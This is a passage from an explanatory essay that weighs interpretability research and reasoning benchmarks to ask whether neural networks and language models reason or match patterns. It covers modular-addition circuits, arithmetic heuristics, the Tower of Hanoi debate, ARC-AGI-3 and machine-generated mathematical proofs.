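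Theorists had proposed designs in which each unit reads only a few inputs. Newgas's network learned the dense solution even when it had enough units for each pair of inputs to have its own. But with ten or more active inputs, training often produced a cruder solution, such as adding the two inputs and multiplying by 0.4. This shortcut does not compute AND, because it gives 0.4 when only one input is active.

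### Addition on a clock face

The best-understood case of a learned algorithm is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and worked out its method. The network places numbers on a circle and adds their angles:

1. For each number a, it looks up cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113). The whole number k determines how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle.
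2. It combines the values for a and b to get the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 if c is correct and lower otherwise.

With k = 1, the correct answer would score barely higher than its neighbours. The network avoided this by using five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adding up the scores. If all five count equally, the totals are:

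| Possible answer | Score with k = 1 | Total for the five values |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 5 |
| Off by 1 | 0.998 | −2.0 |
| Off by 8 | 0.903 | 1.4 |
| Off by 16 | 0.630 | 2.6 |

No wrong answer has a total above 2.6. In the real network, these five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the output scores. When the team discarded everything else in the scores, the network's error went down.

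The network first memorised the training pairs, within about 1,400 passes through the data, and did badly on all others. Over the next several thousand passes, it developed the circular method while retaining the memorised answers, so for much of its training it contained both a lookup table and an algorithm. The training procedure penalised large weights, and accuracy on new pairs rose after roughly 10,000 passes, as the memorised answers faded.

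Even the finished algorithm includes template matching. In step 3, the output for c takes the dot product of its weights, cos(2πkc/113) and sin(2πkc/113), with the values for a + b, which makes it a template detector for one point on the circle.

Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described another way that networks solve the same task, which is to average the points for a and b instead of adding their angles. The direction of the average still depends on a + b. But if the two points lie on opposite sides of the circle, their average is at the centre and has no direction, so the network has to rely on other values of k. A transformer whose attention couldn't vary with the input used this method, while one with ordinary attention added the angles. Attention, which multiplies activations directly, therefore affected both which algorithm the network learned and how efficiently it could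 run.

### Ordinary arithmetic

Language models learn arithmetic from general text, and their methods look less tidy. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied how four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, completed prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Attention heads copied information about the two numbers to the last position, where a small fraction of the units in the later feedforward layers produced the answer.

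Many of these units followed simple heuristics. One responded to subtractions whose answer was between 150 and 180. Others responded to an answer's remainder after division by some number, or to problems in which one of the numbers fell within a certain range. No single unit can do the subtraction, but together they can narrow down the answer. For 226 − 68, the unit for 150 to 180 leaves 31 possible answers. A unit for answers ending in 8 would leave 158, 168 and 178, and another range could exclude the last two.

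The team tested this by switching off the units whose heuristics applied to a given problem. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of other important units. They concluded that the models used a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers.

In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark came to a different conclusion about some of the same models. They found that the models represented the numbers from 0 to 99 on a kind of spiral, with circular components that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. They argued that the models added by rotating this spiral, much as the network for modular addition does, but they couldn't show exactly how the units performed the rotation.

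The two accounts may describe the same mechanism at different levels. A unit that takes one of the circular components as input and applies a threshold responds to certain remainders or ranges, as many of the heuristics do. A researcher can therefore find a collection of rules of thumb in the individual units and a rotation in the activity of the whole layer.

### Tracing a single answer

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, produced individual answers. Because superposition makes single units hard to interpret, they trained a replacement for the model's feedforward layers, made of about 30 million features. Each feature is active only occasionally and often has a recognisable meaning. For a given prompt, the team then mapped which features affected which.

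In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the team replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model was taking two steps, identifying the state and then its capital. The map also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using an association as well as the two-step inference.

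For 36 + 59, the team found two main paths in the model. One estimated the answer at around 92. The other used features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which gives an answer ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. It had presumably learned that explanation from text, separately from the method it used.

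The features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 were also active in different kinds of text. In a list of references, for instance, they helped to predict the year of a journal volume from the volume number and the year the journal began. The model had learned this piece of arithmetic once and reused it where needed. The arithmetic is therefore more like a subroutine than a response to particular words, although the subroutine itself only looks up a memorised fact.

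### Symbols and a shared workspace

Some researchers have found mechanisms that look more like symbols. In 2025, Yukang Yang, Taylor Webb and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B sequences of arbitrary words in which the third word repeated either the first or the second, the kind of task that Webb later used with Li to study routing. They identified three groups of attention heads:

- Heads in early layers replace each word with a code for its role, such as "same as the first".
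- Heads in the middle layers continue the pattern of roles. They resemble induction heads but work on roles instead of words.
- Heads in later layers find the word that currently fills the predicted role and copy it to the output.

When the team transferred activity from these heads between prompts with different rules, the model's answers changed as predicted. This is evidence that training produced something like variable binding without a designer building it in. However, the rules were very simple, and longer deductions may not depend on the same heads.

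In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for representations that serve many purposes. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that a thought becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. The team took no position on whether language models have experiences.

Their method finds a direction in a layer's activity for each word in the vocabulary. On average over 1,000 texts, activity in that direction makes the model more likely to produce the word, either immediately or later. Only a couple of dozen words are strongly active at a time, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's activity. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 had "spider" active in its middle layers, although the word appears in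 neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team replaced "spider" with "ant" in the model's activity, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

In Sonnet 4.5, such exchanges produced the expected new answer 70% of the time on 50 questions with one unstated intermediate step. Exchanging the animals took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answers, by about 17% of its depth, so the model seems to have identified the animal before the number. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the direction for "spider" simply contains some "8".

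A single exchange could also change the answers to several questions. After the team replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. If the model can use one representation of China for all these questions, it doesn't need a separate circuit for every combination of country and question. This would help explain the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded. However, across countries, months, animals and number words, the exchange worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It failed most often for number words, perhaps because the model represents small numbers differently.

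Other tasks didn't depend on these representations. When the model read a Spanish passage, replacing its representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French" changed its example of a famous author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect a French sentence in it. The model used information about language in all these cases but needed the word-like form only for some.

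The method is designed to find only representations that the model can put into words and that match a single token. It would miss reasoning in any other form, and the team thinks the method captures the underlying structure only approximately.

### Valid conclusions as a by-product

A circuit that produces valid conclusions need not be performing logic. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, make this objection about base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training to follow instructions. They consider this prompt:

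"If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,"

Two circuits that researchers had already found in language models are enough to produce the valid conclusion "Sam made dinner". The first lists the names in the text, suppresses any that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining name, "Sam". The second, an induction head, then continues with "made dinner", the words that followed "Sam" earlier.

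If the second sentence is "Sam made dinner", the same circuits produce "Ann had lunch", which is an invalid conclusion because Sam might have made dinner anyway. Chan and colleagues tested 13 base models with 7,600 prompts of each kind, and most models usually gave the predicted sentence for both kinds. Their success with the valid prompts was therefore not evidence that they were using logic.

This control would improve many tests of reasoning. But Chan and colleagues didn't examine the circuits of these 13 models, so a different mechanism might have produced the same answers. Some people who can reason also commit this fallacy, so committing it doesn't rule out an ability to reason.

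Chan and colleagues argue more broadly that base models learn to produce plausible text, not correct answers, so any correct reasoning is incidental to what they were trained for. But plausible text is often correct. Most texts continue "36 + 59 =" with 95, so a network that learns to add will predict text better. The training objective doesn't determine which mechanism the network will learn. Chan and colleagues make a stronger argument when they warn that a model may use different circuits after it has been trained to follow instructions. This is a reason for caution about the arithmetic heuristics, which were found in base models, but not about the experiments on Claude.

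### How much the circuits explain

Researchers measure the completeness of their explanations in different ways:

| Network and task | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer, modular addition | Variation in the output scores that five cosines explain | 95% |
| Smallest GPT-2, choosing the name that occurs once | Preference for the correct name that 26 attention heads reproduce | 87% |
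| Claude 3.5 Haiku, various prompts | Prompts for which tracing gave the team a satisfying insight | About 25% |

The figure for GPT-2 comes from the study in which Kevin Wang and colleagues discovered the name circuit, and it covers only one type of sentence. Joseph Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that such scores also depend heavily on how researchers switch off the rest of the network.

The gaps in understanding are much wider for large models. Lindsey's team warned that even their successful traces captured only a fraction of what the model was doing. Their method also takes the attention pattern as given, so a trace can show that information moved between two words without explaining why attention connected them. In a companion study of a smaller model, the best replacement network predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. The team made up the difference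 with correction terms that have no known meaning.

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* also points out that a trace shows only which features influenced others on one input, not the function that connects them on all inputs or how the weights compute it. Researchers can learn both by reading the weights, but so far they have managed this only for small networks and small parts of larger ones.

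Swapping activity, as in the Texas and spider experiments, tests whether a representation affects the answer, but not how the network formed that representation. A test on unfamiliar problems, like the one BERT failed, can show that the network as a whole doesn't follow a particular procedure, but it can't identify the procedure the network does use. The evidence that a network uses a particular algorithm is strongest when several methods agree, as they do for modular addition.

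### Heuristic or algorithm?

The school method of addition also relies on memorised facts, such as 6 + 9 = 15. It counts as an algorithm because it combines those facts in a way that works for every pair of numbers. A set of heuristics becomes more like an algorithm as it covers more cases with reusable parts, so for a single forward pass the two differ largely in degree.

In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) propose a similar scale for reasoning in written steps. They measure how much of the preceding text a model needs to choose the next token. A model that needs only a little recent text can learn each transition separately and combine transitions in new ways. They call the process pattern recognition if the model needs a lot of the preceding text.

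Learning transitions takes far fewer examples than learning whole solutions. Suppose a route passes 30 junctions, with two roads to choose from at each. There are only 60 roads but over a billion routes. According to one theorem, someone needs to see at most 1,200 random routes, on average, before they have seen every road in 95% of all possible routes.

To test the idea, Nadgir and colleagues trained a small language model from Alibaba's Qwen series to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. Different versions of the model wrote different things before the answer:

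| Text before the answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Each operation and the resulting equation | 97% |
| Each operation only | 59% |
| Nothing | 56% |

Describing a step, such as "subtract 10 from both sides", hardly helped the model unless it also wrote down the resulting equation. When it left out the equations, 17% of its correct answers came after incorrect steps, so its answers were only loosely connected to its steps. When it included them, none did. When researchers inserted an equation from a different problem, the model usually solved the inserted equation, which suggests that it was working from the latest equation rather than the original question.

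The same dependence made the model that wrote equations fragile. When the team replaced some of its operations with random ones, it sometimes undid them and continued, as a perfect reasoner could have. But it made more errors than the model that wrote only operations, because a mistake in one equation carried over into the next.

Larger models seem to be in between. Nadgir and colleagues limited Qwen3-14B to the question and the 70 most recent tokens while it solved school mathematics problems. It kept 75% of its usual accuracy, although its correct solutions were typically around 1,000 tokens long. With 70 random earlier tokens instead of the most recent ones, it solved none. On graduate-level science questions, it needed the 900 most recent tokens to keep 75% of its usual accuracy.

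This scale describes what a model needs to read, not the circuits it uses. A model can in principle repeat its transitions indefinitely, but the one that wrote equations became less accurate when they needed more than 12 operations, the most in its training data. Up to 12 operations, its accuracy held fairly steady as the equations got longer.

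## What successes and errors on reasoning tasks show

Studying the internals of a large model is slow, so most arguments about whether models reason start from their answers. People often infer the mechanism from errors, arguing that if changing an irrelevant detail changes a model's answer, the model was matching patterns.

This argument is partly right. A system that applies a content-free rule without mistakes gives the same answer whatever the irrelevant details are, so a system whose answer changes isn't doing that. But it may still be applying such a rule with mistakes. A calculator whose 7 key sometimes sticks can get 27 + 5 wrong and 26 + 5 right, although it adds by an exact rule. A system can also have more than one mechanism, like the network that held both a lookup table and an algorithm for modular addition, and a single error is no evidence about a mechanism that wasn't in use.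 Finally, the detail has to be really irrelevant, which is hard to arrange.

### Recombining known commands

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published an influential test of this kind in 2018. They invented a small language of commands such as "jump twice and walk left", which a network had to translate into a sequence of actions. A person who understands "walk twice" and then learns a new verb, "dax", immediately knows how to dax twice. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks on some of the 20,910 possible commands and tested them on others. The best network in each test did as follows:

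| Commands held back for the test | Correct |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Those that need longer action sequences than any in training | 21% |
| Combinations with "turn left" | 90% |
| Combinations with "jump", which training showed only by itself | 1% |

The result in the last row looks like learning a language from a phrase book, the weakness that Fodor and Pylyshyn had attributed to such networks. The networks did better on "turn left" because the training data included related commands such as "walk left", whose translation contains the same turn. *The Riddle Riddle* still cites the study as a sign that networks learn surface associations instead of rules that transfer.

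Lake and Baroni's 2023 follow-up weakens that reading. They trained an ordinary transformer on a long series of small puzzles, each with its own invented words and meanings, so memorising word meanings didn't help. The network then had to work out new words from a few examples. It gave the systematic answer 82% of the time, compared with 81% for 25 people on the same task. It also made some of the same mistakes as the people, such as translating word for word when a word stood for an operation. After similar training, it handled new combinations with "jump" almost perfectly but failed on sequences longer than those it had practised.

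So a standard design could recombine words once its training rewarded recombination. The 2018 failure was one of learning and doesn't show that networks can't represent rules for recombining words. A critic can fairly object that people don't need special training on puzzles to do this, although they do spend years hearing new words in familiar constructions.

Large language models needed even fewer examples. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave a version of GPT-3 14 worked examples and had it split each command into parts and solve them in order. It got 99.7% of the long sequences right, compared with 16% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. The model wrote its answers in a compact notation that a short script expanded into actions, so the result depended partly on the script.

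### School mathematics with useless information

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, applied the idea to word problems. The team, mostly at Apple, took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics problems, and turned each into a template. From every template they generated 50 versions with new names and numbers. They also made harder versions with two more conditions, and versions with an extra clause that sounds relevant but isn't. They tested 25 models, including these four:

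| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Useless clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (instruct) | 74% | 75% | 28% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92% | 88% | 63% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 88% | 63% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 94% | 77% |

The second column of scores attracted a lot of attention because a drop there suggests that a model had seen the original questions in training. The drops are mostly small, though. Mirzadeh and colleagues treat them as statistically significant for nearly all models, but concede that they are not significant under a different test, which Desi Ivanova and colleagues recommended. Gemma 2 9B, for example, fell from 87% to 79%, a difference of only about one and a half standard errors if both scores are as uncertain as a score on 100 questions.

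Adding the irrelevant clause lowered accuracy far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Showing Llama 3 8B eight solved versions of the same question without the clause didn't help it ignore the clause, although this helped some weaker models a good deal.

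Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models weren't reasoning and were trying to reproduce steps from their training data. The kiwi answers do suggest a learned habit, since school problems rarely contain an unnecessary number. But the habit affected how the models interpreted the question. They excluded the small kiwis and then did the remaining arithmetic correctly, which the conclusion that they weren't reasoning overlooks.

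The paper also says a pupil with real understanding wouldn't vary this much, but it didn't test any pupils. In a French experiment from around 1980, researchers told primary-school children that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked for the captain's age. 76 of the 97 children calculated an age.

OpenAI's o1-preview was one of the first models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Adding the useless clause reduced its accuracy less than that of the other models tested, and adding the two extra conditions did not reduce it. It still made serious errors. For example, when a problem gave today's prices and mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year, it calculated the customer's bill using last year's prices.

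### Puzzles that get longer

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a second Apple paper, had a bigger public impact. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

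In every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. For the Tower of Hanoi, the decline began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, though they were well under their length limit. They failed at about the same sizes even when the prompt included the solution algorithm and they only had to carry it out.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, appeared within days and made three main objections.

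One criticism concerned River Crossing, which has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. The test had therefore marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those cases. They point out that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

Another objection concerned the length of the answers. At roughly ten tokens per move, a 13-disk solution takes about 82,000 tokens, and the models could write only 64,000. One model broke off its list, writing "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". But an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen admits that the collapse comes well before the limit. He suggests that the models wrongly estimate how much they can write.

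He also asked several models to write a program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi instead of listing the moves. Nearly all the programs were correct, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. This shows that the models could write the algorithm, but not that they could carry it out. They may have reproduced a memorized program, since the puzzle is a standard exercise in programming courses.

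Lawsen's reply contains a more general point, that small errors add up over a long answer. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.73% of the time:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 71% |
| 8 | 255 | 50% |
| 9 | 511 | 25% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0.002% |

This looks like a collapse when plotted against the number of disks, but the model is equally reliable at every size. A sudden fall in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped reasoning.

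A constant error rate doesn't explain the models' errors, however. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40. If a constant error rate had made half of all attempts fail by then, the same model would solve five disks only 58% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so almost every time. It also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. So the models weren't running one procedure with one error rate. Shojaee and colleagues add that DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at eight disks even when they removed the randomness from its choice of tokens. This rules out bad luck in sampling but not other errors, because a model can choose the wrong move without any randomness.

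In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the explanations by testing Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request where the last one ended. The model still failed at around eight disks, so long answers weren't the whole problem. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling with four or more disks. They often made legal moves that shifted the same disks back and forth without making progress.

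River Crossing gave the opposite result. On solvable versions, the model handled 100 pairs in a boat for four, but had most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three. With four seats, two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and these two trips repeat until everyone is across, without separating anyone from their agent. This takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. The five-pair version with three seats takes far fewer crossings but has no such routine. The results from Dellibarda Varela and colleagues therefore partly support each side, since the models could repeat a simple step reliably for a long time but had real difficulty when the right step depended on a plan.

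Newer models can carry out more steps of a procedure. In September 2025, Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models a table of words and numbers and had them look up words and keep a running total. GPT-5, using chain of thought, completed more than 1,000 steps in one answer. The task needs no plan, so it tests execution, which is what remains of the Tower of Hanoi once the solver has the algorithm.

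None of these studies tested people. Few of us could write down 255 moves correctly without a board, but we wouldn't conclude from this that we can't reason.

### People make similar mistakes

Studdiford and Lupyan did make that comparison. Their compass questions were part of a set of 433 questions about everyday events. Each had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. Half the formats asked what happened next and half asked what had caused it:

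| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% |
| 142 people | 71% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 61% |

People were right 92% of the time when an action had its usual effect of changing an object's state, and 79% of the time when it didn't. For instance, nearly everyone knows that soup on a stove gets warmer when Ali turns on the stove, but many people still say "warmer" when the soup is on the table.

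The errors depended on the content in ways that are hard to defend. For example, 79% of people correctly said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew. People were also about twice as likely to think that an empty teapot had made the table wet as to think that an empty jar had. They often repeated an error when the same question came up again, and even wrote a justification for it, so these weren't just lapses of attention.

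Gemma 4 12B, an open-weight model from Google, had difficulty with the same kinds of question as people. Its results correlated with people's at 0.89 across the 22 combinations of topic and format. The match on individual questions was only moderate, though in 15 of the 22 combinations the model agreed with individual people about as well as they agreed with each other. Word frequency did not explain the similarity.

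Errors that depend on content don't set machines apart, because people make them too. Such errors may also come from how the question is interpreted, which could apply to the kiwi problem as well. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that listeners assume speakers mention things for a reason. Someone who reads that Ali turned on the stove may therefore conclude that the stew has something to do with it. An accuracy below 1% can't come from guessing, and suggests that people understood the question differently than intended. If so, they took the detail to be relevant, and their error is partly one of interpretation.

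### Which parts of the model produce the likeness

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked inside the open-weight models. They say they intervened on neurons, but they changed attention heads. They wrote six variations of each question. Three changed the relation that decides the answer, such as from "north of" to "south of", and three changed only the content, such as from "painting" to "mountain".

They took a head's activity from a variation, inserted it while the model processed the original question, and measured how much the model's preference between the two answers changed. A head counted as abstract if changing the relation had more effect than changing the content, and as content-sensitive if the reverse was true. The models had both kinds. They then switched off more and more heads of one kind and checked how closely the model's answers still resembled people's.

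Switching off content-sensitive heads quickly made the models' pattern of errors less like that of humans. Switching off abstract heads reduced the resemblance less than switching off heads at random. The result held across 15 models, and again with new questions that differed in a single noun. This is direct evidence that content-sensitive heads cause the human-like pattern of errors in these models.

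The effect of content-sensitive heads on a model's resemblance to people is weaker evidence that these heads do the reasoning. Resemblance is measured by how well a model predicts which questions people find hard, and that depends heavily on content. A head that worked out "north of" perfectly for every landmark would add nothing to this score, because it would help equally on every question. Switching off content-sensitive heads also lowered the models' accuracy more than switching off abstract ones. That result does bear on reasoning, but it was much less clear statistically. The content-sensitive heads also tend to sit in earlier layers, where damage can affect all the layers that follow.

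The model that best matched people was right 61% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 resembled people less because they avoided many human errors. Studdiford and Lupyan couldn't examine the best-performing models, and say they can't draw strong conclusions about whether those systems use abstract models of the world. They suspect that these systems succeed by choosing better abstractions for each task rather than by relying less on pattern matching.

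### Does this extend to formal reasoning?

Studdiford and Lupyan deliberately tested everyday questions rather than logic or mathematics. Other research shows that content matters there too. In a classic puzzle, four cards have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people must choose which to turn over to check a rule such as "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other". Hardly anyone gets it right. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox changed the rule to "if a person is drinking beer, the person must be over 19", which has the same logical form, and nearly three quarters of their participants solved it. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2024 that content affects language models similarly on this puzzle and on syllogisms.

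Errors in formal tasks look much like those in everyday ones, but the successes look different. A logician can solve the card puzzle with any letters and numbers, and a valid proof stays valid if someone renames its variables. Margolis's supporters can say that the logician has learned more abstract cues, but an explanation of untrained people's errors doesn't explain how trained people succeed.

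It would be useful to repeat the experiment on formal problems. If switching off content-sensitive heads ruined a model's ability to check a proof, that would support the pattern-matching view much more strongly than the finding that it makes a model resemble people less. There is reason to doubt that this would always happen, since small networks trained to add numbers modulo 113 learned one procedure for all pairs of numbers.

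### Riddles without the trick

*The Riddle Riddle* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about people and models. Its researchers collected 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. "What do you call a fly without wings?" has the answer "a walk". "What do you call a fly with wings?" has the answer "a fly". Nine models answered every question ten times, and 100 people answered three riddles and three altered ones each. In another test, the models saw the first 40% of each original riddle and had to continue it word for word:

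| | Real riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Riddles continued almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 51% | 81% | – |
| Average of nine models | 85% | 51% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 35% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 43% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 86% | 43% |

Most models answered plain questions as if they contained a trick, which accounted for 91% of their errors on the altered riddles. Memory contributed to these errors. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

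This is the best evidence in this section for pattern matching in the narrow sense, because the same memory helps in one case and hurts in the other, which a general lack of ability wouldn't explain. It also limits how far Studdiford and Lupyan's comparison applies. People and models may make similar mistakes about stoves and compasses, but here people were too literal and models too inventive.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, yet it gave an inventive answer to only about 3% of the altered ones, so memorising riddles doesn't necessarily lead a model to misapply them. The comparison with people was also uneven. The models had to answer at once, with one sentence of explanation and no chain of thought, while the people had as much time as they wanted. Without a chain of thought, a model has very few forward passes in which to detect that the familiar answer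 doesn't fit. The study doesn't show how much a chain of thought would have helped.

### Games without instructions

On the other side are successes that seem hard to explain as retrieval. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and even the goal. People can solve all of them, and the games used for official scores are not public. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, has reported these top scores in 2026:

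| Month | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, harness with OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that shows the model the state of the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can still see of earlier turns. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models' scores. GPT-6 Astra's two scores came out on the same day, so the 37-point gap between them doesn't reflect progress over time.

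In March, a sceptic could have cited ARC-AGI-3 to show that these systems lacked a kind of reasoning, but by September that was no longer possible. A lookup table of known games couldn't produce either September score, because the games were new to the model. But developers can train on similar games, and a model with enough strategies for exploring games, such as "try each key once and see what moves", would also do well. That would be pattern matching in the broad sense. We can't tell from either score whether the model works out a theory of each game or draws on stored strategies.

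### Research mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level math problems from the research institute Epoch AI, with answers that a computer can check. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the one problem that no model had solved before, and that Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

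The two percentages come from slightly different tests. Epoch published a corrected version in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the new Tier 4 has 43 problems instead of 50. Faulty problems may have caused some of the early failures, but that could explain only part of such a large rise. A bigger uncertainty is how the models reach their answers. Grading depends on the final answer, so a model can earn full marks by testing small cases with a program and guessing the general formula, without going on to look for a proof as a mathematician would.

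Proofs are harder to guess. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The same model was behind OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The manuscripts include a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warns that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

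After one day, mathematicians have not had time to check most of them. Even when there is a Lean proof, people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and judge whether the result is new and interesting. The count of 722 also leaves out failed attempts, so it is not a success rate.

If even a modest share of the claimed new proofs holds up, pattern matching in the narrow sense of retrieving stored answers cannot account for what these systems can do, because a new proof could not have been retrieved. However, Lean checks only whether a proof is valid, so a proof found by blind search would pass as easily as one found through deep insight.

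### Memory, tools and repeated attempts

All of these scores measure a whole system, and the network is only one part of it. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in 5% of its attempts and a program checks each one. After 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 99.4%. The network generates the proofs and the checker confirms which are correct, but the software that runs the repeated attempts accounts for most of the difference between 5% and 99.4%. The network's guesses must still be very good, because a program that typed symbols at random could make a billion attempts without finding a correct proof.

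GPT-3's long commands and the two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 show how much the setup around a model can matter, even when the model stays the same. In the most extreme example, from November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant, an IT company, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks in 1,048,575 moves without an error. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that OpenAI never trained to write long chains of thought. For each move, their software gave the model the rule, the current position and the previous move, and prompted it repeatedly until one answer led the vote by a large enough margin. The software also discarded answers that showed signs of confusion, such as a wrong format.

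Both sides can cite this result as support, as they can with a chain of thought. A pattern matcher chose every move, but ordinary code tracked the position of the disks from one step to the next and corrected the mistakes. Both sides can argue the same way about ARC-AGI-3, where the extra 37 points came from better handling of what the model could remember, and about any theorem that a model proved with the help of a checker.

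Shojaee and colleagues did not let their models use tools. They compare this to a teacher who has students solve an integral by hand, although software could do it at once, to see what they understand. This is reasonable if the question is what the network can do by itself. But a chain of thought is already a kind of external memory, and they allowed that. It is hard to say why 64,000 tokens of notes should count as the model's own reasoning when a ten-line program it wrote for the same purpose should not.
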